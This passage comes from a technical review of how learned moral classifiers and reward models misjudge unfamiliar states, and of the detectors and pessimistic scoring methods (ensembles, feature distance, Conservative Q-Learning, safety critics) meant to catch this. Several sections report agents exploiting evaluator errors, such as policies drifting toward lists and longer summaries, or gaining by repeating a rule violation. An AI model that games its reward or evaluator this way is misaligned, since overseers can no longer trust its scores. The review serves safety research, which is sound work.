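| Unfairness | 171.7 | 89.9 | 22.6 | 13% |

(The paper gives two conflicting figures for a tenth kind, physical harm.)

By this measure, the classifiers carried over to new games quite well for killing and hardly at all for unfairness. The unfairness classifier was the least accurate, at 67%, and missed a third of the cases. The spying classifier caught 97.2% of cases but still closed only 39% of the gap, so recall doesn't explain the rest of the table. Steering depends on comparing the options within one menu, which a classifier can do poorly even if it performs well across thousands of scenes. Part of the remaining gap may also come from the sampling rule, which sometimes picks an option the classifier scored as worse.

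Mujtaba and colleagues don't report how the classifiers did on new scenes from the games they were trained on, so readers can't tell how many of the errors come from unfamiliarity. Because the steering starts only after the agent has been trained, the results show how such errors affect its choices but not how they would affect its learning.

### Deception, betrayal and trespassing

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) looks at earlier MACHIAVELLI results for an agent with an "artificial conscience", a moral classifier that lowers the value of actions it labels immoral. This agent behaved better than the same type of agent without the classifier in ten categories of wrongdoing and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing.

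They suggest that the training labels could explain the result for deception. The classifier was trained on ETHICS, which doesn't clearly label white lies and lies of omission as wrong, whereas MACHIAVELLI counts both as deception. If so, the classifier would approve a white lie in any setting, and unfamiliar scenes aren't really the problem. They also suggest that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option. They didn't have the data to check either idea, and they offer no explanation for the trespassing result.

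A competing explanation for deception is that it replaces violence. Mujtaba and colleagues found that when their agents did less killing and physical harm, they tended to do more deceiving and spying, probably because the menus often include a lie as the milder alternative to violence. An agent that avoids violence would then lie more often even if its classifier had perfect labels for lying. This explanation also fits another result that Swoboda and Lauwaert report, in which GPT-4 agents whose instructions included an explicit rule against lying improved in every category except deception, where they got slightly worse.

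The pattern may not be stable. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their own agents with an artificial conscience, and in their ten games deception fell from 141.8 to 98.4 and trespassing from 197.3 to 102.3. They didn't test betrayal. The agents also kept most of their points, earning 27.7% of those available.

### How far moral labels carry over

Gaps in the labels would matter less if a classifier could apply what it learned from the existing labels to situations that look quite different. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that this is hard. They trained a small language model to identify which moral norm a situation involves, such as fairness or respect for authority, and compared this with learning to tell positive texts from negative ones. As they increased the training set toward 210,000 examples, accuracy on new texts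 approached 100% for telling positive from negative. For identifying moral norms, accuracy improved only slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other.

Their explanation is that situations with the same moral label may have almost nothing else in common. In one of their datasets, "subverting authority" is the label for both throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother. A model that groups texts by wording and subject is unlikely to put these two together.

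Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger models to produce moral judgements and looked for the training examples behind each new answer. In at least 97% of test cases, a model was more likely to reuse the judgement from a training example when its internal representation of that example was closer to that of the new situation. This is a correlation, and today's best models may generalise better than these, the larger of which had only 8 billion parameters. But the finding would help explain why GALAD still does a good deal of harm in the Infocom games while Delphi does so well on new examples from its own collection, whose 1.7 million judgements include a close match for most everyday situations. It also suggests that an exploring agent would benefit more from a few judgements about the places it visits than from another million about everyday life.

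### Rules written by hand

Some evaluators are written as code instead of learned from examples. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) wrote one for Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. One rule forbids killing harmless animals such as cows, another limits the agent to eight units of wood per attempt, and a third forbids killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away.

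A rule like this isn't learned from training data, so it applies in the same way on the first visit to a cave as on the thousandth. Anyone can read it to find out what it will do. Its errors come from what the programmer didn't anticipate. The third rule uses distance as a stand-in for danger, so it classifies killing a distant archer as wrong even when the archer is shooting at the agent. The detector for killings compares the creatures present before and after each step, and it misses a death if a new creature appears in the same slot of the game's memory during that step. Exploration can expose such gaps too, by taking the agent to situations where distance is a poor guide to danger.

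The rules worked well as training signals. Without them, the agent killed a harmless creature in 95% of attempts. The strictest versions of each training method brought this close to zero but lowered the game score by about 16%. The detectors used in training also counted the violations, so these results show that the agents learned to follow the rules but don't show whether the rules were right.

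The study also includes a clear case of a learned evaluator failing outside the range of its training data. Singh and colleagues stated their preferences as a formula and also trained a small network to reproduce them from comparisons between attempts. For the rules on harmless animals and wood, the data included attempts with up to 11 and 26 violations respectively, and the network learned that more violations are worse. For the rule on distant enemies, no attempt in the data had more than one violation. The network learned that one violation is worse than none, but it ranked higher numbers of violations incorrectly. At a game score of 40, it rated an attempt with three violations (−21.9) above an attempt with one (−26.2).

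An agent that had already broken the rule once could therefore gain by breaking it twice more. This did little harm, because even agents trained without the rule hardly ever attacked from a distance. The formula ranks three violations as worse than one without needing an example of either.

### Evaluators that can stay silent

A rule or classifier that always gives a verdict will also give one where it has no basis for it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an evaluator that doesn't have to. The example is a robot delivering a parcel across a narrow bridge, where people may be in its way or may have fallen into the water. A "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a set of rules, watches what the robot does and may correct it. Dargasz defines the judge as a *partial function*, a function that has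 no value for some inputs:

$$\text{MoralJudge}: S \times \mathcal{P}(L) \times A \rightharpoonup \Phi \times L$$

The judge takes as input the state, the morally relevant facts that hold in it (a subset of the list $L$) and the robot's action. If it objects, it returns the duty that the robot neglected, from the set $\Phi$, and the fact that gave rise to that duty. For example, if the robot carries on with its delivery while someone is drowning, the judge returns the duty to rescue and the fact that a person is in the water. The robot then adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and gives it priority over the rules it was following at the time.

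The new rule applies wherever the same fact holds, including in places the robot has never visited, which is an advantage over a classifier that depends on similar wording. But something still has to recognise that a person is in the water. In Dargasz's setup, the simulated environment supplies such facts directly. A robot on a real bridge would need a learned detector, which, like any learned model, could fail in unfamiliar conditions. The judge also can't cite a fact that isn't on the list, so no correction can mention that the ice is thin if nobody included that fact.

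The judge's silence is also ambiguous. Dargasz leaves the function undefined where no judgement is necessary, so silence is supposed to mean that the robot did nothing wrong. But a judge who didn't understand the situation, or had no rule for it, would also be silent. The robot updates its rules only when it receives an objection, so in a state that nobody foresaw, it would carry on with what amounts to a false approval. To avoid this, the judge would need a separate output for "I can't tell", and the robot would have to respond to it differently, for instance by stopping.

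## Detecting that a state is unfamiliar to the evaluator

A detector uses a state $s$, an action $a$ and the evaluator itself to compute a number $u(s,a)$ that should be high when the evaluator's verdict isn't trustworthy. If $u(s,a)$ exceeds the designer's threshold, the system can lower the action's score or ask a person.

### New, wrong or important

Calling a verdict untrustworthy could mean that the input is new, that the verdict is wrong, or that an error would matter. Often one of these is true without the others. A classifier trained on scenes about neighbours and dogs might correctly condemn poisoning a spaceship's crew, even though the scene is new to it. In *Ballyhoo*, "I get glasses." describes a theft, but nothing in this ordinary sentence indicates that to the classifier. A perfect detector of new inputs would therefore flag the poisoning but not the theft.

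Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors don't even measure whether an input is new. Some use a classifier's uncertainty, which reflects how hard it is to choose between the labels the classifier knows. That can be high for a familiar photograph with several correct labels. When the team compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, the detectors gave the unfamiliar one the higher score only about 60% of the time. (Guessing would score 50%. Researchers call this measure AUROC; "ranking accuracy" will do here.)

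Uncertainty can also be low for new inputs. Li and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the detectors also accepted more than 90% of examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets has the same task with different sentences, so the model may have judged many of its examples correctly.

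Whether an error matters depends on what the agent does with the score. Suppose the veto threshold is 50% and three evaluators estimate the chance that an action is wrong at 70%, 80% and 95%. The estimates differ widely, but the veto applies whichever is right. If the estimates were 47%, 50% and 53%, they would differ much less, but the decision would depend on which one the designer trusted.

When comparing two answers, *RewardUQ* puts an interval $r \pm \beta u$ around each reward $r$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\beta$ scales the width. It treats the comparison as confident only if the intervals don't overlap. With margins of 1, rewards of 3 and 0 pass this test, but rewards of 1 and 0 don't. The test ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it treats mistaking poison for medicine the same as mistaking an insult for a joke. A designer could weight each possible error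 by the harm it would do, but the same evaluator would usually have to estimate that harm, in a state where its judgement is already in doubt.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an agent visits 10,000 states, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar states and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The number of flags is

$$0.90 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 90 + 495 = 585$$

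Only 90 of the 585 are right, or 15%, and the detector misses 10 unfamiliar states.

The detector does even worse at finding wrong verdicts. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about 30% of unfamiliar states and 2% of familiar ones, giving 30 and 198 wrong verdicts respectively, or 228 in total. If the detector's flags are otherwise unrelated to the errors, it catches 27 errors in unfamiliar states and about 10 in familiar ones. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar states therefore catches only about 16% of wrong verdicts.

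These figures improve when the agent explores more. If 2,000 of the 10,000 states are unfamiliar, the detector raises 2,200 flags, of which 82% are correct, and it catches 72% of the wrong verdicts. But it misses 200 unfamiliar states instead of 10, and the agent may learn to return to any of those that the evaluator rates too highly.

### Disagreement between evaluators

The most common detector for reward models is an ensemble. The designer trains $K$ evaluators on the same task and uses the standard deviation of their scores:

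$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score. With reward models, the standard deviation needs a correction, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. If two models agreed on every difference but scored every answer 100 points apart, their standard deviation would be about 71 on every answer, familiar or not. Designers avoid this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps each pair's rewards centred on zero.

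Five separate evaluators take about five times as much compute as one. Training several small output networks on top of a single language model takes less, but their errors are then likely to be more alike.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied how much this similarity matters. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and sample of web text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then turned every model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts.

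On new examples from the familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when choosing among many answers. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't. On average, the model that picked a summary gave it a score of 2.88, models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and the rest gave it 2.35. The models also disagreed more as a policy was trained on one model's score.

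Different pretraining therefore makes an ensemble more likely to reveal an error. It also made the average score more reliable. When five of the largest models with different pretraining chose the best of 64 summaries by their average score, a bigger reward model scored their choice above an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The bigger model was trained on the same preference data and may share some of the errors, but a separate language model not trained on those data also rated the ensembles' choices above a single model's.

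Even the most varied ensembles shared errors. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training on an ensemble's score, about half of the policy's answers were. The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the news summaries lost many of their numbers. The ensemble's members all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to give a warning.

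Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose five reward models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words, in which the longer one tends to win, and each model adds between 0.09 and 0.11 points per word. The models give a probability of 71% to 75% that people would prefer a 40-word summary to a 30-word one. For a 200-word summary against the same 30-word one, all five give more than 99.9999%. Their probabilities almost agree, even though a 200-word summary is far longer than any they were trained on. The standard deviation of the longer summary's lead in points does grow, to about 1.3 if the five rates are evenly spaced, but the average lead grows to 17 points, which pushes every model's probability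 close to 100%.

Different pretraining gives the members different internal features, so their extrapolations are less alike. This variety can't correct a bias in their shared preference data, such as the slight preference for longer summaries. The lists are harder to explain, because they were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. All five pretrained models used the same architecture and the same web text, which may be the cause, but the experiments don't test this.

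Training an ensemble on more data of a familiar kind can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar states, because its members become more alike. Li and colleagues showed a related effect in an image classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Their estimate of the uncertainty in its final layer became less useful for detecting other kinds of image as the training set grew.

Later comparisons gave mixed results for ensembles and other established methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested whether several methods could pick out the answers on which a reward model's scores were reliable. Ensembles and most other existing methods did better than picking at random, but their results varied between datasets and measures. The paper's own method, UARM, consistently did best. *RewardUQ*, which didn't include UARM, found that no method was best in every setting, and that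 the language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but did not train a policy on them.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far an input is from the training data in the evaluator's internal features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the average and covariance of those numbers over the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* (here squared) is

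$$u(x) = \big(\phi(x) - \mu\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\phi(x) - \mu\big)$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives a deviation more weight if the feature normally varies little. If the features are independent, one that is 5 units from its average adds 25 to the squared distance when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when its standard deviation is 10. The calculation takes little extra compute because it uses features that the evaluator computes anyway.

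Feature distance fails when the features leave out whatever is new about the input. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance had a ranking accuracy of only 53.7%, because telling a cat from a truck doesn't require features that tell a cat from a dog. A moral classifier could have the same problem, since it has to learn what separates harming someone from helping them, but not necessarily what separates a hospital from a kitchen. If it was trained on kitchen scenes, the distance might not show that a hospital scene is unfamiliar.

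Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, irrelevant features can obscure it. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised ranking accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the team had to see the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and directions chosen for one set worked worse on others. Accuracy improves only slowly as networks get larger. With the largest network the team tested, even a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly on a difficult set.

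The *Bayesian linear head* in *RewardUQ* is a similar measure for reward models. It computes

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi(x,y)^{\top} H^{-1} \phi(x,y)}$$

where $H$ is built from the differences in features between preferred and rejected answers, plus a small constant term. If the training pairs never differed in some direction, the comparisons reveal nothing about how that direction affects the reward, so $u$ is large there. This method needs only one output layer. It scored best in most of the settings, but a set of small output networks did better on one of the three training datasets.

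Feature distance can be low when ensemble disagreement is high. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a language model. The version whose answers were closest to the reward model's training data also caused the most disagreement among three reward models. This is weak evidence, since two unrelated measures would rank three models in exactly opposite orders one time in six. Still, an answer can be close to the average of the training data and fall in a gap between the examples.

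### Density models

A density model estimates how common each kind of input is in the training data, and the detector flags inputs with a low estimate. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump on each of $n$ training points:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad u(x) = -\log \hat p(x)$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ is its width and $d$ is the number of dimensions. In its basic form, the detector compares each new input with every stored training point. It also gets worse as dimensions are added, because the training points are spread more thinly.

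A better density model isn't always a better detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, and its ranking accuracy is 86%. A model centred far to the left of both distributions fits the familiar data very badly, but it rates larger values as more unfamiliar and reaches 92%. Its higher score is luck, because the same model would score only 8% if the unfamiliar data were centred on −2.

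Detecting an unfamiliar input requires comparing how likely it is under the familiar data with how likely it is under the unfamiliar data, and a density model estimates only the first. Large image generators have the same limitation. Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, did not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

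### Prediction error

Random network distillation, which rewards exploring agents for novelty, can also provide a warning that a state is unfamiliar to the evaluator. The designer trains the method's predictor network on the evaluator's data and then freezes it, so that the warning doesn't fade with repeated visits as the novelty bonus does.

*From Curiosity to Caution* improves on this by replacing the random network with the reward model's own internal features, $T(x,y)$:

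$$u(x,y) = \lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $P_\theta$ is the predictor. The extra cost is about the same as scoring the answer once more, and the calculations can run in parallel. To test the detector alone, the paper's team picked the answer with the lowest error from 512 attempts at each of a set of school maths problems, ignoring the reward. The chosen answer was correct 79.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% for a random network and 71.2% for the reward model's own favourite.

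A more accurate predictor can be worse at detecting unfamiliar answers. The larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones in predicting the reward model's features, but they led to worse choices, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

This detector was trained on typical answers from the language model, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, so it flags answers that are unusual for that language model. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. Factoring in the detector's warning dropped it to 996th, probably because the answer ignored the required format. A correct answer in the wrong format might have fallen just as far.

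### Reward models that output a spread

A reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), the network outputs an average reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. It trains on ordinary comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the possible rewards. The uncertainty of an answer is then the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other answers. For two answers, the overlap is

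$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}\right)$$

This method adds only one output to the network, plus some simple arithmetic for each comparison.

PURM's average uncertainty was 0.031 on familiar chat data and 0.046 to 0.065, or 48% to 110% higher, on five unfamiliar datasets covering mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. These dataset averages don't show how reliably PURM could flag a single answer. When the team subtracted the uncertainty from the reward during training, the policy's quality, as judged by a separate reward model, began to fall at around step 3,000 instead of step 1,500.

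The formula works poorly on the kind of error that a policy tends to exploit. If both standard deviations are 1, two answers have an overlap of 1 when their average rewards are equal, 0.14 when the averages differ by 4 points, and 0.0003 when they differ by 8. An answer that the reward model wrongly scores far above all the others will therefore look almost certain, unless its standard deviation is also very large.

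PURM may also be measuring disagreement in the labels more than unfamiliarity. *RewardUQ* puts models that output an average and a spread in the aleatoric category, and PURM's own experiments partly support this. As the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in more of the training pairs, uncertainty rose until about half were swapped, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences. A model that learns from consistently wrong judgements can therefore be confidently wrong about familiar inputs.

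Detectors can be trained to identify unreliable verdicts directly, but they may recognise only the kinds of mistake they have seen. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested detectors on cases where added text, such as a moderation warning attached to the better answer, could flip a reward model's verdict. On new kinds of edit, detectors using the reward model's raw features did little better than guessing. They did much better when a sparse autoencoder first converted those features into a larger set, with only a few active at once.

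### Sudden and gradual changes in agents

Unfamiliar states are harder to detect when an agent is acting, because a detector's scores change even during a normal run. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) controls for this by comparing each step of a faulty run with the same step of a normal one. One detector's ranking accuracy was 90% without this control and 54% with it.

The study tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing, introducing a fault a third of the way through each run. The table covers five of the nine faults and gives results for the detector with the best ranking accuracy. The alarm could come at any point in the remaining 334 steps, and a run with no alarm was counted as 334 steps.

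| Fault | Best detector | Ranking accuracy | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Average steps before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in sensor readings | Density | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 91.9% | 50.9% | 45 |
| Sudden change in movement | Next-state prediction | 92.7% | 17.0% | 297 |
| Gradual change in movement | Next-state prediction | 86.9% | 48.7% | 326 |
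| Delayed sensor readings | Next-state prediction | 69.7% | 84.6% | 323 |

The next-state detector predicts the result of each action and measures the prediction error. It ranked the faulty steps well but often raised the alarm very late, because its threshold was its highest score on normal runs. A detector based on recent trends in the readings caught the gradual change after 81 steps on average, but its ranking accuracy was 79.9%. Ensemble disagreement had an average ranking accuracy of 72% across all nine faults, and Mahalanobis distance averaged 65%.

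Small changes were much harder to detect than large ones. When the fault made each movement 15% larger, the next-state detector's ranking accuracy was 61%, and catching 95% of the faulty steps would have caused false alarms on 70% of normal ones. When movements were 2.2 times their normal size, accuracy rose to 93% and false alarms fell to 17%. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to detect unfamiliar actions, also reports near-perfect detection of large disturbances and weaker results on small ones. An agent that explores gradually could therefore go some way beyond the familiar states before triggering an alarm.

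*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger test of 15 detectors in six environments. The best detector learns how each action normally changes the state and flags departures from that pattern. Its ranking accuracy averaged 95.8%.

But according to the paper, such detectors can miss an unfamiliar state if the result of every step is still predictable. When a robot enters a hospital for the first time, its wheels and the doors work as usual, so the detector would flag nothing, even if the evaluator had never trained on a hospital scene.

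Mittag and colleagues also built a detector for this case, which measures how far the current state and action are from the usual ones. Its ranking accuracy was 86.2%, and combining it with the best detector didn't improve the result. But the main comparison used corrupted sensor readings and stuck controls as faults, so it didn't directly test an agent exploring somewhere new. The detectors also learned what was normal from the agent's own earlier runs. To protect an ethical evaluator, they would have to learn it from the evaluator's training data, and a dataset like ETHICS contains written scenarios, not recorded states and actions.

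## Scoring unfamiliar states pessimistically

Once a detector has estimated how uncertain an evaluator is about an action, the simplest way to use the estimate is to subtract it from the action's score. Under this approach, called *pessimism*, the agent chooses an unfamiliar action only if it looks much better than a familiar one. Pessimism needs no new human judgements, but it makes the agent avoid good unfamiliar actions along with bad ones.

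### Subtracting the spread

If several evaluators give an action an average score of $\bar r(s,a)$ with a standard deviation of $u(s,a)$, the pessimistic score is

$$\bar r(s,a) - k\,u(s,a)$$

where the designer chooses the multiplier $k$. Suppose five evaluators score a familiar action at 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.59, and an unfamiliar one at 0.9, 0.2, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are 0.60 and 0.70, so an agent that goes by the average picks the unfamiliar action. The standard deviations are 0.016 and 0.354. With $k = 1$ the scores become 0.58 and 0.35, and the agent picks the familiar action instead. Any multiplier above about 0.3 has the same effect.

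Now suppose the unfamiliar action is harmful, but all five evaluators give it 0.9. The spread is zero, so the score stays at 0.9 however large $k$ is. This can easily happen, because evaluators trained on the same judgements may make the same errors when they extrapolate.

For costs, the agent adds the spread to the average instead of subtracting it. If five safety critics estimate an action's risk at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 30%, the average is 14%, just under a limit of 15%. Adding one standard deviation raises it to about 24%, so the system blocks the action.

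*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and explains why costs need more caution than rewards. Reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly, but the system compares cost estimates with a fixed limit. An agent that underestimates every cost can therefore exceed the limit even if it ranks the costs perfectly.

### Conservative Q-Learning

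*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds pessimism into the training of a single value estimate, so it doesn't require several evaluators. The method is for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try actions out, which means that no experience ever corrects an overrated action.

Let $\hat\pi_D(a \mid s)$ be the share of the time that the dataset shows action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be a distribution that favours the actions the agent currently rates highly, and let $y$ be the usual training target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Each round of training minimises

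$$\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{push down}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \hat\pi_D}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{push up}}\Big) + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]}_{\text{fit the data}}$$

The first term lowers the values of actions the agent is likely to choose, and the second raises the values of actions in the data. If an action is equally common in the agent's choices and in the data, the two terms cancel out. The third term is ordinary Q-learning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

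If the agent stores its values in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the data show action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the agent would choose each half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, one round raises A's value by 0.44 and lowers B's by 4, so the average value of the agent's own choices falls by 1.78. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is very probably no higher than its true value in any state in the dataset. This guarantee covers only the average over the agent's choices, so a common action can still end up slightly overrated.

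Kumar and colleagues checked this on three datasets of a simulated hopping robot. Their method underestimated the true return by 7 to 43 points. They also tried a common form of ensemble pessimism, which takes the lowest of several value estimates. Even with 20 estimates, the lowest one was too high by about 2,500 points on one dataset, 24,000 on another and 885,000 on the third. They note that uncertainty estimates borrowed from exploration research have generally done poorly on fixed datasets, because the estimates must be very accurate for pessimism to work.

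Conservative Q-Learning has two limitations for an exploring agent. First, it penalises unseen actions only in states that the dataset contains, so it does not directly protect an agent that enters a new room. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may encounter unfamiliar states after training. Second, the method treats the recorded rewards as correct. If a moral evaluator supplied those rewards and overrated theft, the agent would base its cautious estimates on inflated rewards.

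Later work has tried to make the method less cautious. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) point out that the method penalises actions the network could have judged accurately. They lower only the values of actions that are far from any in the data, and prove that for a simplified class of problems this can give an estimate closer to the true value but still no higher than it. In practice, they measure distance by how badly a second network reconstructs the action, and set the cut-off at the average error on the dataset, which some recorded actions are bound to exceed. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces the excess pessimism by training on several recorded steps at a time.

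Shimizu and colleagues assume that estimates near the data are accurate. That is reasonable for the angle of a robot's knee, but in ethics a small change can reverse the verdict. For example, a nurse can use the same hand movement to give the usual dose or ten times that dose.

### Overestimating danger during exploration

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* applies the same idea to an agent that does explore. The critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, and its training reverses the signs of the first two terms above:

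$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \pi}[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[(Q_C(s,a) - y_C)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is now the agent's own growing record of experience, $\pi$ is its current policy and $y_C$ is the training target for the failure probability. In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, a 5% estimated risk for the rare action B would rise to 45%.

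Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold gets stricter as the recent failure rate approaches the designer's limit. Policy training also uses the inflated risk estimates, and each update can change the policy only slightly.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, each new policy has a failure probability of at most

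$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\chi$ is the designer's limit, $\zeta$ is the error in estimating the failure rate from a limited number of attempts, and $\Delta$ measures how much the critic overestimates danger. The third term accounts for the change in policy. It grows with $\delta$, the largest allowed step, and with $\epsilon_C$, the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's choice of action can cause in any state.

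With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the third term is 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability. An average overestimate $\Delta$ of 0.14 would cancel it. So the theorem shows that a large enough deliberate overestimate keeps the agent within its limit, but the overestimate needed may be large compared with the risks involved.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, an agent crosses a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block without toppling it or sending it out of bounds. In the last, a four-legged robot learns to walk. The limit on failures was 3%. The method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. One comparison method, which used an ensemble of safety critics to estimate uncertainty, also got close to zero failures eventually, but the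 conservative critic got there much earlier in training.

Even with the limit set to zero, there were "quite a few" failures, mostly early on, before the critic had learned much. The average fell below the specified limit after about 500 attempts. Stricter limits meant fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

Some early failures are unavoidable because the critic learns to recognize failure from the agent's own failures. The method assumes only that the environment provides a yes-or-no signal for whether a failure has occurred. If a moral classifier has to provide that signal and wrongly approves an act, no failure is recorded and the critic learns that the act is safe.

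The exaggeration also fades as the agent gains experience. When an action becomes as common in the agent's record as in its policy, the first two terms cancel and the extra caution disappears. This makes sense if each attempt reveals whether the action was dangerous. But repeating an action gives a moral classifier no new human judgement about it, so the caution would disappear even though the classifier's score was no more reliable.

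### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward by hand also has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which she never considered. Its terrain detector produces a meaningless reading, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

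They propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. Rewards in their model are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that those weights produce in the environment she designed for. The probability that she really wanted weights $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\eta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

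where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing her reward and $\eta$ reflects how good she is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. A set of weights is therefore likely if her reward leads to behaviour that those weights would rate highly, compared with what her other options would have led to.

Alice's training environment has no lava, so no behaviour there includes steps on lava, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change. It does learn a good deal about grass, which is in the training environment.

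Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot thinks that a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A direct route takes 10 steps and crosses three lava squares, while a detour takes 16 steps. The direct route has an average return of −10 and the detour −16, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. If it compares worst cases instead, the direct route scores −40 and the detour still scores −16. (An agent can apply the same caution to rival models of how the world works, not only to rival rewards.)

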